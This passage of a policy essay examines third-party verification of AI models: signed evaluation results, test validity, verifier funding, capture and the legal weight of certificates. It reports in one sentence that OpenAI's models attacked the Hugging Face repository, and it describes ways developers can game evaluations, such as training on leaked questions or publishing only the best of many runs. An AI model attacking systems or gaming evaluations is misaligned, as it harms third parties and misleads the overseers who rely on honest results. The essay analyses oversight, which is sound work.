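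The signature also doesn't stop a developer from training the model on leaked questions, or from testing 27 variants and publishing only the best record. The developer could also serve customers a different model the next day, unless the hardware signed every answer too. The method also depends on the hardware's signing keys staying secret. In 2025, researchers with physical access to fully updated Intel servers extracted the keys used for such signatures, with equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer that runs its own data center has that kind of access.

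*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looked for these features in the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026. None of the four companies signed evaluation results. OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered tools for running evaluations, but the reports were only as reliable as the company that produced them. Google rented out sealed computing environments but did not offer them through the ordinary interface to its Gemini models.

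Ansari estimates that companies could run models in sealed environments within two or three years, because the technology exists but companies have not built it into their products. Certificates for individual answers would take about five to ten years by the same estimate. One researcher made these ratings, and a second rater who checked seven of the survey's 20 mechanisms agreed on five.

### A sound procedure and a weak test

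Like a certified laboratory, a licensed AI verifier could employ qualified staff and follow its procedures exactly, yet confirm a score that does little to predict how the system will perform in actual use.

Higher assurance levels would not fix this, because what they add is certainty that the company's evidence is genuine. A level 4 audit could rule out fraud and still confirm a high score on a poor benchmark. Brundage and colleagues tell auditors to protect the validity of their tests, but that is a separate task from detecting deception.

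Kalkar and colleagues accept that applying a method correctly does not make it a good method. They want research bodies to validate methods separately and verifiers to disclose when no reliable method exists. One of their models is the US nuclear regulator, which advises comparing computer predictions of reactor behavior with experimental data.

A verifier could test a hiring tool's predictions by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance at work. That could take a year, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The employer would also see only how the people it hired performed, so it would never learn whether the rejected applicants would have done better. Verifiers will therefore often have to say that they cannot tell whether a system predicts what its seller claims. That answer would help buyers, but few companies would choose to pay for it. SB 813 requires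 "documented methods" from verifiers, which is a weaker standard than requiring validated methods.

Accountants apply settled rules about what counts as revenue or debt, but AI evaluators have no comparable rules for what counts as safe or capable. Supporters of the new laws still often compare AI auditors with accountants, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* does.

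Embryo scores might suit a licensed verifier better than AI models do. Sellers replace the scores less often, and sibling studies offer a partly accepted way to test them. A verifier could test a company's score on sibling data that the company had never seen. None of the laws in the table above is aimed at embryo scores.

### Who pays the verifier

AI developers now usually choose and often pay their own evaluators. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI processing that METR used in its investigation. A whole level 1 audit might cost that much.

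Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Suppose each verifier has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a flawed product. If the verifiers' errors are independent, a developer who can try five and publish only the best result has a 67% chance of getting a pass.

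The proposed solution is a compulsory fund. Companies would pay into it according to how much checking they need, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the verifier. Verifiers would submit testing plans with their bids, and the administrator would compare prices only among adequate bids. A verifier's pay would not depend on how many faults it found. American drug companies already pay fees toward the FDA's reviews of their products.

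A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some support for this approach. Economists led by Esther Duflo assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. The economists made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much the payment method contributed. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI system.

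Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They recognize the risk of rubber-stamping and list alternatives, such as payment by insurers or an industry levy, but do not recommend one without more research.

### A small circle of experts

Changing who pays would not make verifiers fully independent. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them share employers, friends and opinions with the developers' staff. People from the same circle helped write the proposals. Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and the 2026 proposal on assurance levels lists contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, among others.

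Developers can also influence what verifiers look for. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 or more people. Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus neglects more common harms, such as a faulty decision about someone's job or benefits. They are right that few buyers of an AI system need to know whether it could help build a weapon, but the public depends on outside experts more than usual for that risk, because ordinary customers will never discover the problem themselves.

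To limit capture, Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from checking companies in which they or their close relatives own shares, and bar verifiers from selling advice to the companies they check. An oversight body would reexamine a random sample of the verifiers' work and could withdraw their status. Brundage and colleagues add waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

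These safeguards are sensible but require many new institutions, including an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitration authority and organizations to certify individual evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these institutions do not exist yet. California plans to license its first verifiers by 2028, so it may well issue licenses before the institutions needed to make them trustworthy are in place.

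### What a certificate is worth in court

A voluntary scheme needs to offer developers something in return, such as legal protection. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defense against some injury claims. Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the enacted law mentions no such benefit. Connecticut's pilot offers a weaker benefit, "evidentiary support" in civil cases, to companies that pass.

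The argument for protection is that it rewards companies for submitting to checks they could otherwise avoid. But a developer could buy a narrow certificate and use it to fight claims from people harmed in ways the verifier never examined. The lawsuit against Natera showed that laboratory certification could already work this way under Michigan's consumer law.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that findings should be "evidence, not verdicts". A court could consider a certificate without treating it as proof that the developer had been careful. This seems the better rule, because a jury could then ask which version the verifier had tested and whether the harm occurred within the evaluation boundary.

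Some proposals would also protect the verifiers. The Great American AI Act would make them immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Without some protection, a small evaluator might be afraid to publish a harsh finding about a rich company. But immunity this broad would also cover a verifier that carelessly approved a dangerous system. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbor that would protect good-faith auditing only if the auditor followed established good practice.
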